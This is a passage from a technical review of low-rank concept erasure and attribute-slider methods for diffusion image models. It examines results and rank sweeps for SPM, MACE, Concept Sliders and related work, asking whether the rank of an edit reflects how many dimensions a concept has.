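Here s_f is the similarity between CLIP's encodings of the prompt and of the concept's name, and T gives the set of tokens in a text. The second quantity is the share of the name's tokens that occur in the prompt. It is included because the adapter should act at full strength on a long prompt ending "in the style of Van Gogh", but that prompt had a similarity of only 0.46 to "Van Gogh". The token count is crude because it can also match unrelated prompts. If "Van Gogh" consists of two tokens, a prompt asking for a delivery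 van contains one of them and opens the gate at least halfway.

### What SPM erased

Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy and generated 800 pictures of each test concept, ten from each of 80 prompt templates. The table gives the CLIP score for Snoopy and the FID for five retained concepts, both of which should be low. Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia are older methods that retrain the model's own weights.

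| Method | Snoopy (CLIP score) | Mickey (FID) | SpongeBob (FID) | Pikachu (FID) | Dog (FID) | Legislator (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 74.43 | – | – | – | – | – |
| SPM | 55.48 | 28.39 | 30.75 | 18.61 | 10.11 | 7.40 |
| ESD | 44.50 | 129.07 | 113.90 | 72.18 | 45.94 | 55.18 |
| Concept Ablation | 59.81 | 110.85 | 79.49 | 71.22 | 96.36 | 55.74 |
| Selective Amnesia | 64.59 | 53.64 | 57.65 | 42.95 | 75.72 | 47.42 |

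SPM disturbs other concepts far less than competing methods do, but it erases Snoopy less thoroughly than ESD. It also did worse on a second measure of erasure, for which Lyu and colleagues used CLIP to test whether each picture was closer to "Snoopy" or to its substitute, an empty caption. The substitute was closer for 20% of SPM's pictures and 78% of ESD's. This comparison may be unfair to SPM, since almost any cartoon could match "Snoopy" better than an empty caption. Lyu and colleagues judge the erasure sufficient from sample pictures, but the numbers alone don't establish that one direction per layer removes Snoopy completely.

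Low rank also does not explain why the edit preserves other concepts. In an ablation that erased Mickey, the same rank-one adapter shifted pictures of Snoopy by an FID of 103.50 without anchoring or the gate, and by 31.28 with both.

The results on painters are stronger. SPM lowered the CLIP score for Rembrandt from 71.57 to 32.69 and for Picasso from 70.16 to 49.22, while ESD lowered them to 34.48 and 57.45. The two methods were about equal for Van Gogh. Lyu and colleagues recommend doubling γ for styles, which doubles the size of the update but leaves its rank at one. For nudity, they doubled γ, tripled η and trained for 15,000 steps instead of 3,000. A detector then found 85.3% fewer exposed body parts in images generated from 4,703 risky prompts.

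Lyu and colleagues also erased single paintings that the model had memorized. After an edit against *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, a copy-detection score comparing the original and edited models' versions of the painting was 0.04. The score was 0.77 for another Hokusai print, *Red Fuji*, and 0.99 for Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*. So rank one was enough to erase one picture, a painter's whole style and a category as broad as nudity, though these three seem unlikely to have the same number of dimensions. Lyu and colleagues adjusted the strength of the edit and the length of training to suit the concept, but kept the rank fixed.

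### How many embeddings carry a concept

MACE starts from a test in which the model still drew a puppy without the embedding of the word "puppy". Lu and colleagues kept the embeddings of all the other words, so the puppy did not have to come from the end-of-prompt marker alone. The attention maps of the remaining words showed the outline of the object whose embedding was missing, in this test and in further examples.

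The text encoder's design explains how this can happen. In CLIP, each token's embedding can draw on the tokens before it, and Stable Diffusion fills the unused positions of a short prompt with end markers. Dozens of embeddings may therefore come after "puppy", and any of them can contain information about it. The test replaced one carrier of the concept with another, which shows that information about "puppy" is in at least two places, and perhaps many more.

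However, a concept can appear in dozens of embeddings along a single direction. If every later embedding were its usual vector plus some multiple of one "puppy" vector u, one row aligned with u could detect the concept in all of them. To count the directions, researchers would have to compare each later embedding with and without "puppy" in the prompt and find how many of the differences are linearly independent.

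This may also explain why UCE can erase an object by editing only the last token of its name. The puppy test changed one position in one prompt, but a weight update acts on all 77 embeddings. A trigger built from "puppy" therefore also responds to any end marker with a similar embedding.

### MACE's first stage cleans the surrounding words

The first stage of MACE is a closed-form edit of the key and value matrices. For example, suppose the target is "airplane" and the generic replacement is "sky". In the prompt "an airplane over the city", the words "over", "the" and "city" may all carry information about the airplane. MACE changes the matrices so that these words give the same keys and values as they would in "a sky over the city". The objective is UCE's with an added weight on the retained terms, so it is solved the same way. Unlike UCE's, MACE's edit list contains the surrounding words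 and omits the target's own embedding.

As in UCE, the length of this list limits the rank. If CLIP computes each word's embedding only from that word and earlier ones, the words before "airplane" have the same embeddings in both prompts and add nothing to the rank. Each later word can add one. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write more prompts for each target, which lengthens the list.

### The second stage suppresses attention

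The second stage deals with the name itself. For each target, Lu and colleagues generate eight pictures with the original model and use a segmentation program to mark where the object is. They add noise to the pictures, run them through the U-Net, and read off the attention maps of the target's tokens. Training then minimizes

$$\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{l}\lVert A^i_{t,l}\odot M\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where S is the set of target tokens, A is the attention map of token i in layer l at noise level t, and the mask M is one on the object and zero elsewhere. The loss is small when the image positions that show the object pay no attention to its name.

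Most of the training uses noise levels between 200 and 400 out of 1,000, which come late in generation. The early steps produce a rough face that could belong to anyone, so changing them to remove Bill Clinton could also damage pictures of Bill Murray.

The trained part is a LoRA on each key and value matrix. With rank one, the update to a key matrix is a column b times a row dᵀ. The attention score between an image position with query q and a token with embedding x becomes

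$$\frac{q^\top W_Kx+(d^\top x)(q^\top b)}{\sqrt m}.$$

The row d determines which tokens the update affects, and the column b determines how much the score changes at each image position. The update can suppress dogs if dᵀx is positive for the word "dog" and b has a negative product with the queries in the region where a dog is forming. Those queries can differ in any other way. The softmax gives the lost attention to other tokens.

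A layer's attention map is computed without its values, but training can still use the value matrices because they change the image features that reach the next layer, and therefore that layer's queries.

The hyperparameter table in the MACE paper lists r = 1 for every experiment, covering ten object classes, groups of 1, 5, 10 and 100 celebrities, a set of 100 artistic styles, and explicit content. Other settings vary a great deal. For objects, the weight on preserving the original matrices ranges from 0.1 for trucks to 1,000 for cats. The ablations compare the method's components and the effect of tuning keys or values alone, but they don't test a higher rank. The experiments therefore show that rank one can work, but not whether a second direction would help.

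To erase explicit content, Lu and colleagues trained a separate rank-one LoRA for each of the four words "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". Detections of exposed body parts fell by 85%, from 743 to 111. SPM achieved about the same reduction with the single word "nudity", although the two groups may have set up their detectors differently. The number of rank-one adapters depended on how many words the researchers chose.

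### Results on ten everyday objects

Lu and colleagues ran their test with MACE, UCE and two versions of ESD on the ten everyday categories from the CIFAR-10 dataset. ESD-x retrains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u retrains other parts of the U-Net. The table gives the average accuracies in percent and the combined score.

| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Other nine classes | Combined score |
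|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.63 | 83.64 | 98.63 | – |
| MACE | 8.49 | 10.53 | 97.35 | 92.61 |
| UCE | 13.54 | 23.18 | 98.45 | 85.48 |
| ESD-u | 18.27 | 16.26 | 86.76 | 83.69 |
| ESD-x | 26.93 | 31.61 | 97.32 | 76.91 |

MACE's biggest advantage over UCE is on synonyms. After each method edited the model to erase "truck", CLIP still recognized a truck in 50.00% of UCE's pictures for words like "lorry", compared with 9.38% of MACE's. UCE did slightly better on the other nine classes, and the two methods were nearly tied on cats.

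The CIFAR-10 results don't show how much of MACE's gain comes from the rank-one LoRA, because MACE also removes traces of the concept from surrounding words and trains on extra prompts. In an ablation on 100 celebrities, the first stage alone left 67.79% of the targets' pictures recognizable, so it isn't enough by itself at that scale.

ESD retrains whole matrices without limiting the rank of the update, yet both versions of it left the erased object recognizable more often than MACE did. Unrestricted rank didn't guarantee better erasure, but the methods also have different training goals, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of rank.

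### Neither edit is one-dimensional as a whole

The rank-one limit applies to each layer separately. A rank-one adapter for a layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs has 2,560 parameters, so SPM's total of roughly 430,000 would cover about 170 such layers. Each layer's adapter has its own v_reg and can respond to a different pattern, and a change in one layer also alters the inputs to the next. Within one denoising step, a layer that works on image features calculates v_regᵀx separately at every position in the grid, so its adapter can add a large multiple of the same column at one position and almost none at another.

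For any one prompt, SPM's update has rank one in each layer, but a gate changes the update's size from prompt to prompt. The gate compares the whole prompt with the concept's name, which a single row acting on one input vector can't do, so part of recognizing the concept happens outside the adapter. Merging the adapter into the model's weights would remove the gate.

The gate also responds to the name in the prompt rather than to the picture. Lyu and colleagues give an example in which the prompt mentions Mickey and the adapter changes the picture, even though the original model had not drawn him.

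If MACE's first stage is given n surrounding embeddings, its update to each matrix has rank at most n, and the LoRA raises that limit to n + 1. The first stage uses the same n rows in all 32 key and value matrices, but each LoRA has its own row, so the stacked updates can have rank n + 32. MACE's last stage merges the LoRAs for different targets by solving another least-squares problem, which can change the rank again.

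### Ranks on newer transformer models

These results are harder to carry over to newer image generators. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the text embeddings stay the same from one layer to the next. In a transformer such as FLUX, text and image vectors attend to each other, so the vector for a word changes as the picture develops. A row that picks out "dog" in one layer may therefore not do so in the next.

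*EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a LoRA-based method for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), the method trains adapters only on the query and key matrices for text, in the blocks that keep separate weights for text and image. One part of the training combines an ESD-style loss with a penalty on attention to the target's tokens, and shuffles the prompt's words so that the adapter doesn't learn to suppress a fixed position. The other part preserves image quality and pushes the target's attention features away from those of its synonyms. *EraseAnything++* (2026) extends the work to video and tests it on FLUX and the video model Open-Sora.

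Some models go further and process text and image vectors with the same weights. When Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, applied ordinary fine-tuning methods to one of these, Z-Image Turbo, the output collapsed into noise. Their solution is to apply the LoRA to text tokens only. If H holds all the token vectors as rows, and S is a diagonal matrix with ones for text and zeros for image positions, the layer computes

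$$H'=HW+SH\,\Delta W .$$

Image tokens still pass through W alone. As in SPM, a switch outside the low-rank matrix determines where the edit acts.

The table gives their results for nudity on Z-Image Turbo. They adapted the older fine-tuning methods to the same text-only scheme because those methods would otherwise have failed.

| Method | Detections of nudity | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
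| Unedited model | 649 | 26.33 |
| Z-Erase | 161 | 26.46 |
| UCE | 157 | 38.38 |
| MACE | 199 | 28.75 |
| EraseAnything | 294 | 26.63 |

Z-Erase removed about as much nudity as UCE with far less damage to ordinary pictures. It was much less effective on objects such as churches and pizzas. Jiang and colleagues report that their CLIP-based measure fell from 24.7 to 23.1 for the erased objects and twice as much, from 32.1 to 28.9, for concepts that should have stayed the same. Z-Erase did much better on painting styles, where the measure fell from 33.6 to 26.1 for the target and only from 27.6 to 26.9 elsewhere.

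Another edit changes no weights. It finds the target's token in the prompt and sets all attention to that token to zero. With a plain prompt, this removed the concept from pictures, which the swap in the puppy test did not do, so the backups may matter less in Z-Image. But a misspelling such as "Eiffle" brought the concept back. After this edit, 21.75% of prompts with ordinary wording and 82.81% of those with adversarial wording still produced nudity, compared with 10.52% and 24.91% for Z-Erase.

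Concepts are even harder to erase from models that generate a picture in one to four steps. Ziv and Sharif found that existing methods erase much less from these models than from the slower models from which these were derived. Slight changes to the weights can also drastically alter a fast model's next step, so a small edit may disrupt a fast model more than it disrupted Stable Diffusion 1.4.

It is not yet clear whether rank one is enough on transformers. The ablations in the main text of *Z-Erase* vary the loss and the tolerance for damage, not the rank. UCE did poorly on FLUX, where the edited models still generated most golf balls and churches, so at least one rank-one method can fail. But UCE doesn't train its update, and on FLUX it changes only the first layers that handle text. A rank-one adapter trained in every block might do better.

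## Attribute control with trained low-rank sliders

Concept Sliders, which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, let users adjust an attribute by degrees, for example to make a face slightly older or a storm slightly worse. Each slider is a LoRA trained for one attribute, and a number sets its strength. Most of the experiments used Stable Diffusion XL, and some used Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### The guided target

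Training an age slider takes three prompts: a target c_t such as "person", a positive prompt c₊ such as "old person", and a negative prompt c₋ such as "young person". The edited model P* should generate an image X from the target prompt with probability

$$P^*(X\mid c_t)\;\propto\;P(X\mid c_t)\left(\frac{P(c_+\mid X)}{P(c_-\mid X)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

The fraction is large for images that fit "old person" better than "young person", and η sets how much this matters. By Bayes' rule, P(c₊|X) is proportional to P(X|c₊)/P(X), and P(X) cancels in the fraction. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image, so the same sum holds for the predictions:

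$$\epsilon^*(X,c_t,t)=\epsilon(X,c_t,t)+\eta\,\big[\epsilon(X,c_+,t)-\epsilon(X,c_-,t)\big].$$

The frozen original model computes the right-hand side at denoising step t. Training then adjusts the LoRA until the edited model's prediction from the word "person" alone matches this result. SPM's erasing target has a similar form, so the same kind of training can control or suppress a concept.

The difference in brackets varies with the noisy image and the denoising step, since ageing a man in a hat and ageing a woman on a beach require different changes to the picture. When Gandikota and colleagues call a slider a direction, they mean a direction in weight space.

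That direction can include unwanted attributes. The instructions for Gandikota and colleagues' code warn that a plain age slider makes all the old people male. To prevent this, they name the attributes that should stay fixed and sum over them:

$$\epsilon^*(X,c_t,t)=\epsilon(X,c_t,t)+\eta\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\big[\epsilon(X,(c_+,p),t)-\epsilon(X,(c_-,p),t)\big].$$

With "male" and "female" on the list, training compares old men with young men and old women with young women. The features that make a picture look male or female are then on both sides of each subtraction and mostly cancel. The same method holds race fixed. The list changes what the adapter learns but not its maximum rank.

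### The scale and the image pairs

Once training is over, the user picks a scale α, and the model runs with the weights

$$W=W_0+\alpha\,\Delta W.$$

A larger α makes people older, and a negative α makes them younger. The update has the same rank for every nonzero α.

The slider is off during the first denoising steps, which set the layout of the image. This preserves the background and lets the user raise α further before the image becomes distorted, but it somewhat weakens the edit. A slider's precision therefore depends on when it is applied as well as on its rank.

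The negative direction doesn't always work as well as the positive one. Across 15 sliders, Gandikota and colleagues found roughly symmetric changes for attributes with a clear opposite, such as expensive and cheap. For attributes that are hard to negate, such as glasses, the effect of the negative direction soon levelled off.

Some attributes are hard to describe in words, so Gandikota and colleagues also train sliders from pairs of images. With scale −1, the LoRA learns to predict the noise added to the "before" images, and with scale +1, the noise added to the "after" images. The instructions suggest four to six pairs. A slider trained on pairs with small and large eyes increased average eye area 2.75-fold, with an LPIPS of only 0.06. Two methods for teaching a model new concepts, Custom Diffusion and Textual Inversion, changed eye size less and had LPIPS values above 0.2.

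The pairs can also come from another image generator. Gandikota and colleagues varied single neurons in StyleGAN, an older type of model, to change features such as cheekbones or the distance between the eyes. They then trained sliders to reproduce these changes in Stable Diffusion XL.

### The age ablation

To find out which parts of the method matter, Gandikota and colleagues trained the age slider without the terms that hold race and gender fixed, and then without the limit on rank. They tested each version on 2,500 images. CLIP change is the increase in CLIP score for the desired attribute. Interference is the share of images in which the person's apparent race or gender changed. The paper calls interference a percentage, but the values look like fractions, so 0.10 presumably means 10%.

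| Version | CLIP change (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | Interference (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Without the limit on rank | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Without the terms for race and gender | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The low-rank slider beats full fine-tuning on all three measures. It ages people more while changing the rest of the picture less, so its low LPIPS doesn't come from a weak edit. This is good evidence that limiting the rank helps, at least for this attribute.

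But CLIP change is an imperfect measure of control. *FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling et al., 2025) shows sliders that score well on it even though the image changes abruptly at one point on the scale and hardly at all elsewhere.

The ablation also can't separate the effect of the update's rank from the effect of its overall size. Full fine-tuning adjusts far more weights and may have changed the model too much. Stopping it earlier or penalizing large changes might have helped as much as limiting the rank.

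### Whether low-rank training finds a minimum

The last row of the table is evidence against the claim by Gandikota and colleagues that low-rank training "identifies the minimal concept subspace". The version in that row had the same rank limit, yet it changed race or gender in 36% of images, almost twice as many as full fine-tuning with the extra terms did. Low rank alone did not isolate age, and most of the isolation came from the prompts.

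The comparison also has only two settings, low rank and unlimited rank, and finding the minimum rank would require testing several ranks. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports such a test or states the low rank used. Every example command in the released code sets the rank to 4. *CASL* (2026), which uses Concept Sliders as a baseline and says it follows the original implementation, also lists rank 4, with adapters in the U-Net's linear and convolution layers but not in its cross-attention layers. The ablation therefore probably compares rank 4 with unlimited rank, and it can't rule out that rank 1 would work as well.

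In *Text Slider*, Chiu, Fang and Chen (2025) trained sliders inside the text encoder at ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32. Higher ranks made the edit break down at smaller values of the scale α. For age, the usable range of α was 0 to 0.4 at rank 4, 0 to 0.2 at rank 8, and 0 to 0.1 at rank 16.

The rank multiplied by the top of the range is 1.6 in all three cases, as expected if the size of the update grew in proportion to its rank. A rank-8 slider at 0.2 would then be about as strong as a rank-4 slider at 0.4. The range may therefore shrink more because of the size of the update than because of the number of directions in it. The lowest rank tested was 4, so this sweep doesn't locate a minimum rank either.

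### Control is not removal

A slider has a single control because α is the only free number in W₀ + αΔW. This is true even if ΔW has full rank. If researchers can train a model to follow some path from young to old, they can let the user move along it by changing one number, however many dimensions age has.

Suppose that wrinkles, hair colour and posture vary independently in the model's pictures of old people. A slider might change all three together, in fixed proportions. The user would control one number and could not put grey hair on a smooth face, but the model would still need three dimensions to represent every combination. An edit that removed old age would have to cover all of these combinations, including those the slider never produces, unless it blocked the words that prompt them. The sliders based on StyleGAN neurons illustrate how a slider's path can differ from the model's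 own variation, since their paths come from a different network.

Recent work on image editing makes rank an even less plausible measure of an attribute's dimensionality. *SliderEdit++* (Zarei, Nag and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier method that trains one LoRA to make an editing model ignore its instructions. At α = 0 the model carries out the whole edit, at α = 1 it leaves the image unchanged, and values in between give a partial edit. The same adapter works for many different instructions, so if its rank measured dimensionality, all these edits would have the same number of dimensions.

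Zarei and colleagues also explain why moving in a straight line through the weights need not change the picture smoothly. The update passes through many nonlinear layers, so doubling α doesn't double its effect on the output. Training had fixed the model's behaviour only at the two ends of the scale, so a person's hair colour could change suddenly in between. To fix this, they penalize the model when its prediction halfway between two scales differs from the average of its predictions at those scales. They also penalize the largest factor by which each layer's update can stretch a vector. A matrix's rank doesn't determine this factor, which can be large at rank one and small at full rank.

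### Many sliders for one concept

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, looked for many directions within a single concept. They generate about 5,000 pictures from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and convert them into CLIP vectors. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these vectors vary most, the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. For each direction vᵢ, they train a separate adapter to minimize

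$$1-\cos(\Delta\phi_i,\,v_i),$$

where Δφᵢ is the change that the adapter causes in a picture's CLIP vector. The loss is zero when the adapter moves the picture exactly along vᵢ.

The experiments used 32 such sliders for a concept like "monster" and 64 for artistic style. In the style tests, adding directions improved the results, but the gains became small after about 40 directions. Concepts also differed in how much they varied. The 50th component for "person" was about as large as the 20th for "waterfalls".

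Each of these sliders can have rank one. With a fixed training budget, rank-one adapters reproduced the range of artistic styles the model can produce better than higher-rank ones did, so *SliderSpace* uses 40 rank-one directions by default. This is a different task from ageing a face, but it suggests that not every slider needs rank 4. It also shows that a concept can need dozens of sliders even when each has rank one.

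Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the pictures vary along them, and the researchers choose how many to keep, so forty doesn't measure the dimensionality of artistic style either. The directions also come from CLIP's embeddings of finished or nearly finished pictures, not from the diffusion model's activations. The method finds finer differences between faces when FaceNet, a face-recognition network, replaces CLIP. Some of the resulting sliders for "person" also work on dogs, so they aren't specific to people.

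### Control without changing the image network

FreeSliders, by Ezra and colleagues, uses the guided target directly instead of training an adapter. At each denoising step after the first few, the original model makes three predictions, for the base, positive and negative prompts. FreeSliders combines them using the formula for the guided target, with η as the slider. The weights never change, so the update has rank zero.

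The FreeSliders paper compares its method with Concept Sliders on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten attributes and 100 starting images for each. The CLIP-based measure of range was 2.85 for FreeSliders and 2.54 for Concept Sliders, a small difference given the reported spread of about 0.8 for both. Average LPIPS was 0.018 for FreeSliders and 0.062 for Concept Sliders. Concept Sliders were very slightly smoother. FreeSliders took 9.5 seconds to generate a result, compared with 6.5 for Concept Sliders, but avoided 22 minutes of training per slider.

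Precise control therefore does not require a low-rank update. In Concept Sliders, the update stores an approximation of the guided target, so the model can produce the effect with one prompt instead of three.

Chiu and colleagues get similar control by training only the text encoder, without any training on the image network. Their sliders learn to add the difference between the encodings of "old" and "young" to the encoding of "person". They also tested Attribute Control, which learns an adjustment to the text embeddings and changes no weights. The table gives their results for age.

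| Method | What training adjusts | Trained numbers (millions) | Stable Diffusion XL: CLIP change | LPIPS | Stable Diffusion 1.5: CLIP change | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | U-Net | 4.32 (XL), 2.91 (1.5) | 2.012 | 0.052 | 2.018 | 0.080 |
| Text Slider | Text encoder | 1.53 | 2.904 | 0.072 | 1.289 | 0.066 |
| Attribute Control | Text embeddings | 0.02 | 2.668 | 0.057 | 1.470 | 0.035 |

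Each method ran at only one strength, so the results don't establish which is best. But all three changed people's apparent age, and Attribute Control used less than a hundredth as many trained parameters as Concept Sliders. If Concept Sliders had found the minimal subspace for age, it would be surprising that a much smaller edit works about as well.

A Text Slider also works without retraining on other models that share its text encoders, including the transformers Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Because the same slider works with several image networks, its rank can't be the number of dimensions that age has in those networks.

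### A light that one slider could not turn off

If an attribute were a single line in weight space, one adapter should work equally well in both directions. Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026) tested this with lamps in photographs of rooms in *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*. They trained on about 320 pairs of pictures, each showing the same room with a lamp on and off. FLUX.1 Kontext is a model that edits a picture according to an instruction.

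Their method runs the model twice on the same input, with the adapter at scales +s and −s. If v is the model's prediction, the adapter's own contribution is approximately

$$\Delta=\frac{v(+s)-v(-s)}{2s}.$$

Subtracting the model's outputs at opposite scales cancels anything that doesn't depend on the sign of the scale. Δ_A is this difference for the task of turning the lamp on, and Δ_B is the difference for turning it off. A penalty on ‖Δ_A + Δ_B‖² pushes the two towards being exact opposites.

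Golenderov and colleagues tried using one adapter both to turn lamps on, with a positive scale, and to turn them off, with a negative scale. Turning lamps on worked about as well as before, but turning them off worked much worse. They attribute this to missing information, since a bright lamp can hide the colours and shadows that the model has to restore. Their final system has a separate adapter for each task and uses the negative scale only in training.

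The paper doesn't state the adapters' rank or give figures for this comparison, so we can't use it to infer how many dimensions lighting has. The comparison does show that an adapter that adds an attribute well may fail to remove it when reversed.

### Fifty sliders at once

Gandikota and colleagues report that users can combine more than 50 sliders without degrading the images. If each slider has rank 4, fifty of them add up to an update of rank at most 200 in each layer, so a layer with 320 inputs and outputs has room for all of them to act on separate directions. The actual rank may be lower, because nothing in the training of separate sliders makes their directions differ.

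The evidence for the claim is a set of example images made by turning on the sliders one after another. The model still produces coherent images, but checking whether the 50th slider changed what the first had set would require measuring each attribute as the others vary.

Zhu, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *CompSlider*, measured this kind of interference for age and four emotions, using 7,500 images. Their entanglement score was 27.22% for Concept Sliders and 14.04% for CompSlider, a model that learns 16 sliders together. The methods ran on different image generators, which may account for part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues attribute the interference to correlations in the training data. If people of different ages smile to different degrees in photographs, an age slider of any rank may also learn something about smiling.

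They also found that the same smile setting gave an open or a closed smile depending on whether they applied the smile slider or the age slider first. The order would not matter if they had added both updates to the weights, so they were presumably applying the sliders one after another to successive versions of the picture. *CharGen* (2025) reports a similar problem with portraits on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Applying Concept Sliders in sequence gradually destroyed facial detail, while adding their weight updates together first avoided this.

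Even sliders that act on separate directions in every layer could interfere, because later layers mix their effects. Zarei and colleagues therefore penalize overlap between the sliders' effects on the model's output. They run the model with one slider on at a time and train the sliders so that the resulting changes in its prediction are orthogonal.

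## Experiments that vary the rank

Most of the edits described so far used only one rank. The published rank sweeps are small, and most cover one concept or one group of concepts on one model.

### What a sweep can establish

If an edit of rank r passes every test, the smallest rank that can pass those tests is at most r. This upper bound may not hold for other tests. For example, an edit that passes when the prompt says "Mickey Mouse" may fail when the name is misspelled, and the bound then holds only for correctly spelled prompts.

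A failure at rank r is harder to interpret. The task may need a higher rank, or training may have failed because of too few steps, a bad learning rate or an unlucky starting point. To establish a lower bound on the required rank, researchers would have to show that no edit of rank r works, and training tries only a few of the possible edits.

One mathematical fact helps in reading a sweep. Any update of rank one also satisfies a limit of two, four or eight. If L*(r) is the lowest training loss that any update of rank at most r can reach, then

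$$L^*(1)\;\ge\;L^*(2)\;\ge\;L^*(4)\;\ge\;L^*(8).$$

Raising the rank limit never makes the best possible loss worse. If the measured results get worse at a higher rank, either training missed the best update at that rank or the tests measure something the loss leaves out. The second is common because the loss is usually computed on noise predictions, while the tests are run on finished images.

Suppose a rank-four edit works and a rank-three edit fails. Singular value decomposition splits the working edit into a sum of four rank-one matrices, ordered by size, and dropping the smallest gives the closest rank-three matrix. If this trimmed edit still works, rank three is enough and training failed to find a working rank-three edit. If it fails, there is stronger evidence that the edit needs a rank of at least four, although another rank-three matrix might still work.

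In the sweep of text-encoder sliders by Chiu and colleagues, the size of the updates seemed to grow in proportion to their rank, so a higher rank also meant a stronger edit. A fair sweep would tune the strength separately at each rank and compare the damage at equal levels of erasure.

### Mickey Mouse at four ranks

Lyu and colleagues varied the rank of SPM, their gated adapter, while erasing Mickey Mouse from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured erasure by the CLIP error rate, the percentage of Mickey pictures that CLIP matched to an empty caption instead of to "Mickey", so a high rate means strong erasure.

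| Measure | Unedited model | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey (CLIP score) | 71.94 | 63.04 | 61.96 | 62.70 | 62.01 |
| Mickey (CLIP error rate) | 2.50 | 13.50 | 15.25 | 14.88 | 16.62 |
| Snoopy (FID) | – | 31.28 | 32.08 | 31.21 | 32.04 |
| SpongeBob (FID) | – | 36.02 | 37.01 | 36.09 | 36.58 |
| Pikachu (FID) | – | 25.62 | 26.60 | 26.06 | 26.27 |
| Dog (FID) | – | 7.40 | 8.43 | 7.53 | 7.96 |
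| Legislator (FID) | – | 10.67 | 11.94 | 10.69 | 10.99 |
| MS-COCO (FID) | 13.24 | 13.25 | 13.26 | 13.23 | 13.25 |

Lyu and colleagues see "no discernible trend" and conclude that one dimension is sufficient. The rank-1 edit lowers Mickey's CLIP score by 8.90 points, and raising the rank to 8 lowers it by only another 1.03.

The four ranks fall in the same order (2, 8, 4, 1) whether sorted by how far they lowered Mickey's score or by how much they damaged each of SpongeBob, Pikachu, dogs and legislators. The edits therefore seem to differ slightly in overall strength, perhaps by chance, and there is no sign that a higher rank made the edit more selective.

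Even at rank 8, CLIP matched fewer than 17% of the pictures to the empty caption. An ablation at rank one suggests what limited the edit. Lyu and colleagues removed SPM's two protections for other concepts, the anchoring loss in training and the gate during generation, separately and together.

| Rank-one edit | Mickey (CLIP score) | Mickey (CLIP error rate) | Snoopy (FID) | Legislator (FID) | MS-COCO (FID) |
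|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both protections | 63.04 | 13.50 | 31.28 | 10.67 | 13.25 |
| Anchoring loss only | 53.67 | 35.12 | 50.33 | 27.29 | 13.12 |
| Gate only | 54.06 | 41.12 | 42.25 | 28.34 | 13.28 |
| Neither | 45.68 | 78.88 | 103.50 | 60.61 | 13.66 |

Removing both protections lowers Mickey's score by 17.36 points, whereas changing the rank moves it by at most 1.08. Removing them also raises Snoopy's FID by 72.22, while the FID varies by 0.87 across the ranks. A rank-one update can evidently change pictures of Mickey far more than any edit in the sweep did. The scores probably varied so little across the sweep because the protections limited the edit more tightly than the rank did.

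The protections make the rank sweep a weaker test than it first appears, because a second direction might help an edit that is free to erase more thoroughly. Testing this would require a sweep without them. Lyu and colleagues' account implies that there is nothing left to erase. In their sample pictures, Mickey is already gone with both protections in place, and they attribute the lower scores in the ablation to changes elsewhere in the image, such as the background. If they are right, the CLIP score can't be used to compare successful edits, and it could also miss a modest benefit from a second direction.

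Strength also matters more than rank. Lyu and colleagues kept the rank at one when erasing Snoopy and raised the erasing strength η from 0.5 to 10. Snoopy's CLIP score fell from 57.49 to 50.59, and the CLIP error rate rose from 18.13% to 41.38%. Mickey's FID increased only from 27.06 to 29.80.

The sweep covers only Stable Diffusion 1.4. Lyu and colleagues also applied rank-one adapters to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, and the targets are again absent from the sample images. This gives the upper bound of one some support on newer U-Nets.

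An experiment on removing nudity showed the same pattern as the SPM ablation. In *GRACE*, Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained small adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a penalty on changes outside a measured set of feature directions. Each adapter contains a nonlinear step, so it has no single rank. The full method and three variants, each with one component removed or replaced, all reduced the nudity rate to 0.0%. FID on ordinary captions was 19.27 for the full method and 28.30 without the penalty.

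In GRACE, the choice of layers had a large effect on erasure. The unedited model produced nudity in 62.71% of images. Adapters in the middle of the U-Net reduced the rate to 24.7%, adapters in the half that enlarges the grid reduced it to 16.8%, and using both sets reduced it to zero. Varying only the rank in each layer can't reveal this effect.

### Rank as room for the edit

Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, ran a sweep in which rank had a different role. They started from the observation that removing dozens of celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 also makes the model worse at drawing people in general.

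SuPLoRA groups related targets under a parent concept. Nine kinds of bird, including the macaw, jay and bald eagle, share the parent "bird", and 30 celebrities share the parent "person". A clustering algorithm forms the groups from CLIP similarities, and a language model names the parents. Each group gets one adapter on the key and value matrices. Training uses MACE's attention-suppressing loss on the targets and the usual denoising loss on the rest of the picture.

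In a LoRA update BA, the matrix A reads the text embedding and B writes the change to the output. (Tu and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.) SuPLoRA fixes A before training, with rows orthogonal to the main directions of the parent's text embeddings, and trains only B. For any embedding p that lies within those directions, Ap = 0, so

$$(W_0+BA)\,p=W_0\,p$$

whatever values B takes. Training can't change the layer's response to the protected part of "bird".

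Tu and colleagues also work out what this does to each training step. Suppose that full fine-tuning would change the weights by G, which equals −α g hᵀ for an input h, an output gradient g and a learning rate α. The gradient for B is g hᵀAᵀ, so the step on B is GAᵀ, and the weights change by

$$G\,A^{\top}A .$$

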